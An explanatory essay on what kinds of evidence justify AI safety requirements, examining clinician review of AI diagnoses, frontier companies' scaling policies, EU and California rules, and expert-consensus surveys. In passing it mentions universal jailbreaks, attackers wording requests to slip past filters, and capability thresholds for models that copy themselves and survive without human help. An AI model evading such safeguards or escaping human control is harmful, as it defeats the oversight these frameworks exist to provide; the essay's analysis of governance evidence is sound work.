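# What Kind of Evidence Should Justify a Requirement in an AI Safety Framework

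## What does a safety requirement claim, and what could support the claim?

An AI safety framework sets out what an organisation must do to keep the risks of an AI system acceptable. Some frameworks are laws, some are professional guidelines, and some are policies that companies write for themselves, as the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done. Each duty in a framework is a requirement, and the measure it calls for is a control, or safeguard, such as human review of an AI system's output, an outside audit, or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Controls take time and money, and people usually adopt them because they believe the controls reduce harm. Whether a particular control reduces harm is a question of fact, and support for the claim that it does can range from a vote to a randomised trial.

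For example, since 1 September 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* has required a health care practitioner who uses AI to help with a diagnosis to review all the records that the AI creates. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 and a knowing one up to $25,000. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) is broader and says a licensed physician must review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. Without the legal detail, the requirement is that a clinician must review every AI diagnosis.

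### The claims inside one requirement

That looks like a single instruction. But anyone who defends it as a safety measure has to believe at least five things:

1. The harm is real. AI systems get diagnoses wrong often enough, and badly enough, to hurt patients.
2. People will comply. Clinicians will look at the output on a busy afternoon and not just click "approve".
3. The control works when people use it. A clinician who looks at a wrong diagnosis will notice and correct it.
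4. The control does not cause greater harm of its own, for instance because clinicians overturn correct diagnoses or hold up urgent treatment.
5. The benefit is worth the cost, which here is mostly clinicians' time.

Health policy panels already keep such questions apart. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure in which a panel judges separately how serious a problem is, how large the good and bad effects of a proposed measure are, how certain the evidence is, what the measure costs, and whether anyone can carry it out. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly separates whether an AI company's framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it from whether the company will follow it.

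The claims should be kept separate because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppose a hospital audits 10,000 AI diagnoses and finds that 400 were wrong. The audit is good evidence of a hazard, but it doesn't show how many of the 400 errors a reviewing clinician would have caught. That number could be low, since a scan that fools the software may also fool people. The size of the hazard matters when weighing a requirement's benefits against its burdens, because a 10% cut in a large harm is worth more than a 10% cut in a small one. But it doesn't show that the cut will be 10% rather than zero.

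Proof of compliance has the same limit. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) imagine a checklist that an auditor might use: the overseer has had training, the overseer knows about the tendency to over-trust the machine, and there is a stop button. A hospital could meet every item while its reviewers missed every error. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, says that reviewers who merely rubber-stamp are formally part of the decision but provide no meaningful oversight. Laziness is not the only cause. In a trial with 40 clinicians who read knee scans, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), over-reliance on the AI accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made while using it.

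People who test a control can easily forget the harm it might add. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective human oversight as oversight that makes harms rarer and less severe, and it counts the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those of the AI. By that standard, a study would be incomplete if it recorded only the AI errors that reviewers fixed and not the correct outputs that they spoiled.

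### From the rule to the harm

A rule affects a patient only through a series of steps. Some share of firms (here, hospitals and clinics) comply. Within those firms, the control reaches some share of the cases that would otherwise end in harm. Of the cases it reaches, it stops some share. If nothing else changes, the overall effect is the product:

fall in harm = compliance × reach × effect where used

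If 80% of firms comply, the control reaches 60% of the harmful cases in those firms, and it stops half of the cases it reaches, then harm falls by 24%. Of 1,000 harmful cases, 800 arise in firms that comply, and the control reaches 480 of those and stops 240. Someone who had read only a trial of the control would expect harm to fall by 50%.

Reach is the easiest of the three numbers to overlook. Even in a hospital that complies fully, a case can escape review because the AI raised no alert. In this example, a control that stopped every case it reached would still cut harm by only 48%. Improving the control so that it stops 60% of the cases it reaches instead of 50% would increase the total reduction in harm from 24% to about 29%, while extending its reach from 60% to 90% of cases would increase it to 36%.

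The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the firms that comply are typical. If the 20% that ignore the rule are more careless and cause half of all the harm, harm falls by 15%. It also assumes that nobody used the control before the rule took effect. If 30% of firms already did, the rule reduces harm from 910 cases to 760, a fall of about 16%. Finally, it leaves out any new harm. If reviewers overturn enough correct diagnoses to injure 60 patients, the net number of cases prevented in the original example drops from 240 to 180.

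Health researchers have done this calculation with real data. Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues (2015), in *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management*, cite an earlier finding that the effectiveness of the standard malaria drugs dropped from 98% in theory to about 38% by the time patients took them. Some patients never sought care, some providers gave the wrong medicine, some patients stopped the course early, and some pills were fake. Galactionova and colleagues multiplied together the shares of cases that got through each step in 43 African countries, and estimated that between 8% and 72% of malaria fevers were cured, depending on the country. The worst losses came at different steps in different places. *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating malaria, calls this pattern "effectiveness decay". Karim, Cobos Munoz and colleagues (2020), in *A systems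 approach to assessing complexity in health interventions*, add that the multiplication is valid only if each share is a conditional probability, measured among the cases that got through the previous step.

Unlike a malaria parasite, an AI company can read a rule and deliberately adapt to it. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that firms rearrange their systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, and that compliance can become a performance that leaves the underlying risk unchanged. Paz concludes that simple causal chains are the wrong model for AI rules altogether. That probably goes too far, especially as Paz's own data come from engineering students, not AI firms. The multiplication is still valid arithmetic, but Paz's objection shows that the numbers can change once a rule is in force, so estimates of reach or effect made beforehand may no longer hold.

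### Four kinds of support

The most common support for a control is endorsement, where experts or stakeholders state that it is important, desirable or effective. In June 2026, for example, delegates of the American Medical Association adopted policies that call for physician oversight of AI in patient care and insurance coverage (Physicians Practice, 2026). "Important", "desirable" and "effective" mean different things. A doctor can rate review as highly important because misdiagnosis is terrible, yet have no opinion on how many misdiagnoses review would catch. Alaga and colleagues accept expert agreement as a sign that a framework is credible but rank it below empirical evidence, partly because experts may be biased.

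An argument by analogy supports a requirement with the record of a similar control in another field. Nuclear energy and aviation, for example, routinely use overlapping safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Alaga and colleagues count such layers in favour of an AI framework, but warn that evidence from other domains may not carry over. Someone defending clinician review might cite pharmacists' checks on doctors' prescriptions. How much that helps depends on whether an AI's mistakes resemble a doctor's, and on whether the clinician has anything like the pharmacist's independent knowledge of the right answer.

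An argument from mechanism explains, step by step, how the control would prevent the harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a proposal that a human overseer is effective if and only if the person has the power to change the outcome, access to the information needed to judge it, enough self-control to act on that judgement, and the right intentions. Such arguments are often better at showing that a control cannot work than at showing that it does. If a clinician cannot overturn the AI's output, we know without a trial that their review cannot help. The European Union's AI Act reflects this point. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the Act's oversight article requires a human who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. But a clinician who meets all four conditions might still catch nine errors in ten or one in ten, and we cannot determine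 which from the mechanism alone.

A measured effect is the difference in an outcome with and without the control, estimated by comparison. For human oversight, Langer and colleagues suggest having overseers monitor an AI system for a set period and recording whether they detect bad outputs, step in when they should, and override accurately. To measure an effect, researchers would also have to run the same cases without the overseers, or with a different arrangement of them, and compare the results. Of the four, only a measured effect produces a number for the chain above, and it normally does so for just one link. For example, a trial in which the researchers make sure that every clinician reviews every case cannot show how many would do so in ordinary practice. Such studies are also slow and expensive, they require people who know how to run them, and a result from one hospital may not hold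 in another.

### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

One way to compare these kinds of support is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the control works than if it does not. When the evidence is about as likely either way, the ratio is close to 1 and it should not change anyone's mind much.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a medical association would endorse physician review with 95% probability if review prevented harm, and with 85% probability if it did not, since doctors have other reasons to want the final say. The ratio is 95/85, or about 1.1. A person who began at 50% confidence that review works should move to about 53%. Now suppose a trial would report a benefit 80% of the time if review works and 5% of the time if it does not. The ratio is 16, and the same person should move from 50% to about 94%. Someone who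 started out more doubtful, at 20%, should end up at 80%. (The rule is to multiply the odds by the ratio: odds of 1 to 4 become 16 to 4.)

In the same example, a refusal to endorse would be stronger evidence than an endorsement. The association would withhold its support 5% of the time if review works and 15% of the time if it does not, so a refusal should lower a person's confidence that review works from 50% to 25%. An expert's opinion is informative when the expert could plausibly have said something else. For the same reason, a trial can be weak evidence if its design would have produced a favourable result whatever the truth.

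### Harm and its stand-ins

Even a well-run comparison may measure the wrong thing. Harm can be rare, slow or hard to see, so researchers often replace it with a surrogate outcome that is easier to measure. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of medical trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition of a surrogate.

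The substitution is sometimes safe, and high blood pressure is the usual example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that large trials had shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the makers of a new blood pressure drug need only show that it lowers the pressure. In other cases the substitution is disastrous. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials of 1989 and 1992, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths among the patients who took them.

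For AI, typical surrogates for harm are the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks or the share of AI diagnoses that a clinician signs off. A filter could block 99% of dangerous requests and still prevent very little harm, if the few people able to do real damage are the ones who know how to word the 1% that get through. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures that computing researchers use to assess the ethics of AI systems. More than half assess the model itself, only about a quarter assess how users interact with its output, and many have no clear connection to where people experience the harm. Such surrogates can still be useful, but they need support from studies in which the surrogate and the harm changed together, as blood pressure has.

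### Requirements that rest on rights

Some requirements rest on people's rights rather than on an expected reduction in harm. The Texas act that requires practitioners to review AI records also requires them to tell patients that they used AI in the diagnosis. Telling patients does not make the diagnosis more accurate. The argument for it is that patients are entitled to know how their doctors reach decisions about them, so the duty would lose little of its justification if a trial found that disclosure had no effect on patients' health. The World Medical Association similarly derives its rules on informing patients from the rights to information and self-determination, and it adds a right, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment.

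Evidence still matters here, but for different questions, such as whether practitioners actually tell their patients and whether patients understand what they hear. A disclosure buried on page nine of a consent form does not fulfil the duty. Rights can also count against a control that works. Moberg and colleagues note that some people oppose compulsory helmets or vaccines because they value autonomy, even when they agree about the benefits and harms. The GRADE procedure therefore treats autonomy as part of a measure's acceptability, separate from its effects.

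Many requirements, such as clinician review, rest on both grounds. The World Medical Association describes physician judgement as "both an ethical imperative and a practical necessity". The ethical part is that a person, rather than software, should answer to the patient for the decision. This is a view about legitimacy, which people can hold whatever the error rates are. The practical part is a prediction, which could be false, that patients will come to less harm when a physician checks the machine.

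## What reasons do existing frameworks give for their requirements?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their safety frameworks mostly as conditional promises to apply safeguard Y if a model can do X. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. In a typical example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintain certain protections if a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. These protections include software filters on dangerous requests, access controls for the trusted users Anthropic exempts from the filters, rewards for outsiders who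 find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

A promise like this contains two factual claims, that X makes a model dangerous and that Y makes it safe enough again. Tests of what a model can do are evidence for the first claim but not the second, just as a count of wrong AI diagnoses does not show how many a clinician would catch.

### Anthropic's reasons before version 3

Anthropic originally grouped its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left the higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

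Some of the early numbers had little evidence behind them. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. A year later Anthropic removed the figure, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) adds that it had not designed its tests in one risk area to establish the buffer. It also demoted a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, which it says it chose partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. And it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. These reasons are sensible, but they come from experience of running the policy, which shows which rules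 staff could follow and not which rules reduced harm.

Other changes rest on an argument about how the harm would happen. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It reasoned that the biological threat depends on large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests) than through theft. An outsider can follow this argument and see where it might fail. A thief who posted the stolen model online would also put it in many hands, so the argument works only if that is much less likely than a jailbreak. Anthropic ranks the two routes in its changelog but gives no estimate for either.

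### What version 3 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, giving competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This is also an argument from mechanism, though about an industry rather than a safeguard, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, above all in biology, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the strictest controls might be impossible for one company to achieve. For instance, the research organisation RAND describes the highest level on its security scale for AI models, which should withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

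Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), report a further reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. They think the competition problem is real, and they came to see the rewrite more favourably than they did at first. But they also see drawbacks in it, because Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable and turned its plans for stronger security into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

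Those reasons are mostly about whether Anthropic could meet a requirement or bear its consequences. Another change, less noticed than the loss of the pause commitment, affects the evidence. For future models, the policy no longer lists the controls a developer must have. Instead, it recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that, for example, individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It mentions controls only as things such an argument will "likely require". Anthropic says it made this change because a fixed list is too rigid.

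This standard is more demanding in principle, because a company can satisfy a list by installing everything on it, whereas the new argument has to address the effect on harm. Anthropic recommends the standard to the industry but binds itself to it only in special cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses how effective its safeguards are, but its chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for it. The annual third-party check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures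 but not whether they worked.

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Three of them revised a capability threshold, which determines when a requirement applies. The hardest threshold to define was the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 3.1 clarified that this means twice the rate of progress in what AI systems can do, not twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 then excluded cases where AI tools speed up the work but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress unchanged. None of the four changelog entries reports a change to a safeguard because of new evidence about how well it works.

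### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The frameworks of the other two leading American companies have the same structure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises both as they stood on 3 June 2026. The index is a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

| Framework | If | Then | Who judges whether the safeguards suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches "High" capability (it worsens existing routes to severe harm) or "Critical" (it opens new ones) | High: security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Critical: safeguards during development too, or a halt | An internal Safety Advisory Group advises, but company leaders can overrule it |
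| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", which signals a risk of severe harm | A matching level on RAND's security scale, plus safeguards on use | A governance function inside the company reviews the case before release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model passes a threshold for weapons, sabotage or automated research | Existing filters and security, more monitoring, published Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases |

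OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives a risk full treatment only if, among other conditions, someone can describe a causal path from the model to harm on that scale. To choose safeguards, staff map the routes to harm, pick a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure its effectiveness and what result counts as a pass. This would measure each safeguard's effect, at least on a surrogate such as the share of attacks blocked. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI lists "potential" safeguards and "potential" tests without committing to either.

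Google DeepMind gives a reason for each security level it recommends. The strictest level it uses, RAND's level 4, applies to models that could automate AI research because, it argues, a thief could use such a model to build still more powerful ones, with long-lasting consequences for society. This explains why theft would be bad but does not show that level 4 security would prevent it. Google DeepMind also adopts only the goals and principles of RAND's scale, not the concrete measures in RAND's report, so another company could claim the same level with quite different security measures.

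OpenAI also allows its requirements to change because of what rivals do, rather than because of a finding about the safeguards. It may relax them if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly says it is doing so, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its own safeguards remain more protective than the other company's.

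### What the law asks companies to justify

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose measures came from expert judgement and consultation. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the Code and published it in July 2025, after several rounds of comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

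Every signatory to the Code must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, it must set a measurable threshold of acceptable risk, leave a margin in case a safeguard fails, and justify why its approach ensures safety. The company therefore bears the burden of proof for its choice of controls. Some of the Code's requirements come with a short explanation of how they would help. For example, signatories should test models in an open-ended way because this may uncover behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

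California's Senate Bill 53 requires less. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards against catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Breaking its framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Because developers choose their safeguards, they can make compliance easier by committing to weaker ones.

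State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill after California's governor vetoed a stricter one, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. Between the veto and the new bill, a group of experts convened by the governor recommended transparency rules, partly by analogy with the tobacco and energy industries, where companies had known more than the public about the harm from their products. The law therefore rested on expert advice and analogy. These support a prediction about how companies behave when others can see what they are doing, but they provide little evidence about any particular safeguard.

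Both legal texts also drew on the company frameworks. Anthropic counts the two texts among the successes of its policy, and Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for the regulation. "Industry already does it" and "the law requires it" are therefore not fully independent reasons, since a company may defend a practice by citing a rule that was based on what companies already did.

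### Medical rules

Medicine has the strictest evidence rules of the fields considered here, but they apply mainly to products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic AI software as a medical device. If a device needs full approval, its maker must supply "valid scientific evidence" that it is safe and effective. The regulation defining this phrase lists well-controlled investigations first and excludes unsubstantiated opinions. Most AI devices avoid full approval because their makers use a form of analogy, showing that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one.

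The FDA assesses whether medical software does its job, such as finding strokes on a scan, rather than whether the surrounding duties reduce harm. For instance, since the end of 2022, federal law has let a maker get advance permission for planned changes to its software if it describes how it will test each change before release. The reasoning behind these plans is that tests agreed in advance should catch a bad update without forcing the maker to apply again each time. This is plausible, and a comparison of devices with and without such plans could test it.

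In Europe, makers of medical devices must likewise produce clinical evidence about the product. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it classed many AI medical devices as high-risk and proposed extra duties for them, including risk management, good data and human oversight. The proposal's explanatory memorandum supported these duties by citing ethics guidelines from an expert group the Commission had appointed, and noted that more than 350 organisations had piloted them. Such a pilot can show that organisations are able to use a guideline, but someone would also have to count injuries to show that patients are safer.

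Hospitals that buy AI tools have begun to write their own frameworks. FAIR-AI, published in 2025, tells a health system how to evaluate a tool before using it and how to monitor it afterwards. It draws on a literature review, interviews with patients and other stakeholders, and a design workshop. This evidence is mainly endorsement, as it is for consensus guidelines such as FUTURE-AI. Oddly, informed opinion is often enough to justify the procedure for supervising a diagnostic tool, although the FDA's rule does not let the company that sells the tool rely on unsubstantiated opinion to show that it works.

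### Why the most popular control need not be the best

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them into 23 groups. The largest group was testing and auditing, with 127 measures, followed by risk management with 125 and data governance with 57. Few of the measures concerned aligning models with human goals and values, even though the researchers consider this fundamental to preventing catastrophe. They warn that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance.

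There are several reasons to take that warning seriously. First, the researchers define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, but a measure only had to appear in one of the documents to enter the database, and nobody had to show that it reduced either. Many entries don't even specify which risk they address, which makes it hard to explain how they would reduce it, let alone test whether they do.

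The counts also depend on how people word the documents and sort the entries. A document that lists red-teaming, benchmarks, internal audits and external audits separately adds four entries to the largest group, while one that lists only "thorough testing" adds one. Testing is also an unusual control because it doesn't prevent harm by itself. It reduces harm only if it finds a real problem and someone then fixes the model or holds it back.

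Most importantly, the 13 documents are not independent. They include two surveys of expert opinion, a draft of the EU Code, the vetoed California bill, and an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Their authors read one another's work and often belong to the same professional circles. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each recommendation of a control is 1.2 times as likely if the control works as if it does not. Thirteen independent recommendations would then multiply the odds that it works by 1.2 thirteen times, or about 10.7, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 91%. If twelve of them were copied from the first, confidence would reach only 55%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, and we can't work out where from a count of mentions.

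### Scoring the frameworks

Scores seem to be a better guide than counts, and the most detailed ones come from a study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. In the study, first published in December 2025, they assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of these four areas. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

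The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, for version 2.2 of its policy rather than version 3, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a score of 34% does not mean "a third of the way to safe". They give the example of a company that earns a high mark for promising an outside audit and then hires an incompetent auditor. All 65 criteria derive from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues add that many of the criteria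 match practices that experts had endorsed in a 2023 survey. The benchmark is thus based on analogy and endorsement. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap to 54% could make AI substantially safer, but they acknowledge that this assumes better frameworks go with lower risk, which the benchmark does not test.

Stelling and colleagues used a few of the criteria to check whether companies give evidence in advance that their safeguards are good enough to meet their own thresholds. For safeguards against misuse, no company scored above 25%. For security against theft, Amazon scored highest, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. No company came close to specifying a numerical target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The frameworks mostly explain why a dangerous model needs safeguards and promise to test them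 later, but they usually don't explain why the safeguards should be sufficient. Companies may give better evidence in their technical reports.

### A test of credibility, and who applies it

The GovAI rubric by Alaga and colleagues includes a "credibility" criterion that addresses this gap. Graders judge how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. They should look for a clear causal pathway from each part of the framework to lower risk, and for empirical evidence that supports the pathway, ideally from controlled experiments or case studies that others have reviewed and replicated. They should also consider whether relevant experts find the pathway believable, though this counts for less than the empirical evidence.

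The first question about a promise of outside audits is how an audit would reduce harm: the auditor finds a flaw, and the company hears about it in time and fixes it. The second is whether audits have done this, in AI or in a comparable setting. The number of experts who like the idea matters only after those two questions. Alaga and colleagues also insist that credibility does not depend on current best practice. They suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. If so, a company could follow every recommended practice and still deserve a poor grade.

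Alaga and colleagues propose applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies (in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own) and audits. All three use experts to assign the grades, so a credibility grade is itself an expert opinion. Asking experts "how good is the evidence that this works?" is still better than asking "do you support this?", because the first question gives them something to check. But the grade can be no better than the evidence they have. Credibility is also only one of seven equally weighted criteria, so a clear and well-staffed framework could earn a good average without any evidence that its safeguards work.

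Later graders have used parts of this test. Stelling and colleagues cite the rubric and expect a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria to do well on it too. That seems right for rubric criteria such as transparency, but it does not follow for credibility, because a company earns marks on most of the 65 by describing a process, whatever the evidence behind it.

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute gave seven independent experts a file of evidence on nine companies and asked them to grade each company in six areas. For safety frameworks, the file follows SaferAI's four headings and summarises what each document contains, but the grade definitions call for indicators that demonstrate the effectiveness of safeguards and for affirmative evidence of safety. The Institute set no fixed weights, so a reviewer who cared most about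 evidence could grade on it. For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published none, failed.

The reviewers' published comments suggest that they were mostly judging other things. They praised detailed definitions and risk tiers, and criticised vague thresholds, weak oversight and the retreat from promises to pause. Another part of the index covers results, including how AI models perform on safety benchmarks and what harms they have reportedly caused. But those results describe a company's models as a whole. To attribute them to a requirement, the Institute would have to compare models developed with and without that requirement, which it does not do in the index.

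## What does it show when experts or stakeholders endorse a control?

In medicine, endorsements often come from Delphi studies, in which a panel rates a list of proposals over several rounds. The organisers decide in advance what share of favourable ratings a proposal needs, and the proposals that reach it become the guideline. Researchers who study frontier AI have mostly run single surveys instead, then recommended the most popular measures to companies and regulators. Either method produces a figure such as "96% agreed", but the meaning of that figure depends on which question people answered, who stayed to answer it, and whether a bad proposal could have failed.

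### How ratings become requirements

Health CARE-AI is a set of ten principles for using AI in health care, research and the training of health workers. Sonnenberg, Wiljer and colleagues developed it and describe the process in *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care* (July 2026). They started from guidelines on professional conduct on social media, which they discussed with 24 people at two professional meetings. They then held focus groups with another 37 people and ended with ten draft principles.

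For the next stage, the team asked people in an online survey to rate the importance of 61 statements from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (extremely important). Under rules the team had set beforehand, a statement passed if at least 70% of people rated it 4 or 5 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 or 2. The team would remove a statement if at least 70% rated it 1 or 2, and would reword any other statement and put it to another vote. Fifty-eight statements passed, and the team removed none.

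The panel could drop a statement only if 70% of its members, who had volunteered to help write principles for responsible AI, called it unimportant. Under the final principles, health workers should be honest about their use of AI, obey the law and protect patients' privacy, among other things, and it seems unlikely that any panel would reject those.

Of the 242 people who started the first round, 120 finished it. The organisers then invited only the 103 people who had expressed interest in a second round, and 75 of them completed it. This time they voted to include or exclude each revised principle, or said they were undecided, and every principle passed. Seventy-two of the 75 (96%) agreed that the framework as a whole clearly defined what professionalism requires when people use AI.

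At the end of the first round, the figure for a similar question had been 89% (110 of 124 people). The text may have improved before the next round, because the team revised every item in response to 1,887 comments. But the figure could have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their mind, if 72 of the 110 people who agreed came back and only 3 of the 14 others did. Sonnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that dropouts may have biased the results, but did not formally investigate why people left.

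Under one of the ten principles, AI should complement human judgement and professionals should verify its output. This is close to the Texas rule on clinician review. The votes show that most participants consider the principle important, but nobody in the study estimated how many AI errors a professional would catch. Sonnenberg and colleagues describe the guidance as "consensus-validated", meaning that people agreed with it, although validating a medical test normally means comparing its results with the truth.

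They also acknowledge that repeated rating can mute dissent, so that people may only be agreeing on the "least-objectionable wording". The first principle shows how this can happen. It began as a "personal responsibility", became a "professional duty" after the focus groups, and ended as "both an individual and collective duty". Almost nobody could object to the final version, but it is harder to say who has broken it.

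### What "highly recommended" rests on

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline published in the *BMJ*, was a larger effort. Over two years, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 practices for building and using medical AI.

Six groups of three experts, all from European projects on medical imaging, drafted 55 recommendations for a guideline. A panel of 72 rated each one on a five-point scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers took the recommendations with more than 90% agreement forward for discussion, merged some, and discarded those that drew a lot of criticism, which left 22. In later rounds they widened the scope from imaging to all of health care and expanded the list to 30. They also invited comments from 44 new experts and held four online meetings to settle the remaining disputes. In the final vote, all 30 recommendations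 passed with less than 5% disagreement. The voters were members of the consortium that wrote the guideline, so they were partly voting on their own work.

The guideline labels each practice "recommended" or "highly recommended". The members also chose these labels, sorting the practices in the fourth round, once for research prototypes and once for tools ready for use on patients. Periodic audits, usage logs and human oversight, for example, are "recommended" for prototypes and "highly recommended" for finished tools, on the reasoning that a tool used on patients needs to meet a higher standard. That is sensible, but the stronger label reflects how much is at stake, not how well audits or logs work. A doctor could easily misread it, because in many clinical guidelines a strong recommendation partly reflects strong evidence.

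Lekadir and colleagues give two reasons for human oversight: medical AI is a high-stakes field, and policymakers and regulators increasingly require oversight. The high stakes are a reason to want some effective control, while the growing requirements are a reason to comply rather than evidence that oversight works.

The proposals that panel members criticized most in the early survey were mainly those that prescribed a specific method instead of a general aim. Members later dropped a proposal for third parties to carry out the clinical evaluations because they thought it impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. Leaving out these proposals probably made the guideline easier to adopt, but a specific method is also something that someone could test. The panel kept "Engage interdisciplinary stakeholders", which covers everything from a monthly meeting to a single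 questionnaire, and a trial of one would provide little evidence about the other.

### The surveys behind frontier AI recommendations

In frontier AI, the method goes back to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey contained 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

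All 50 statements had a positive average rating. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 individual ratings. Outside audits, red-teaming and pre-release risk assessments each had the support of 98% of respondents. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which leaves about 15 seconds per statement.

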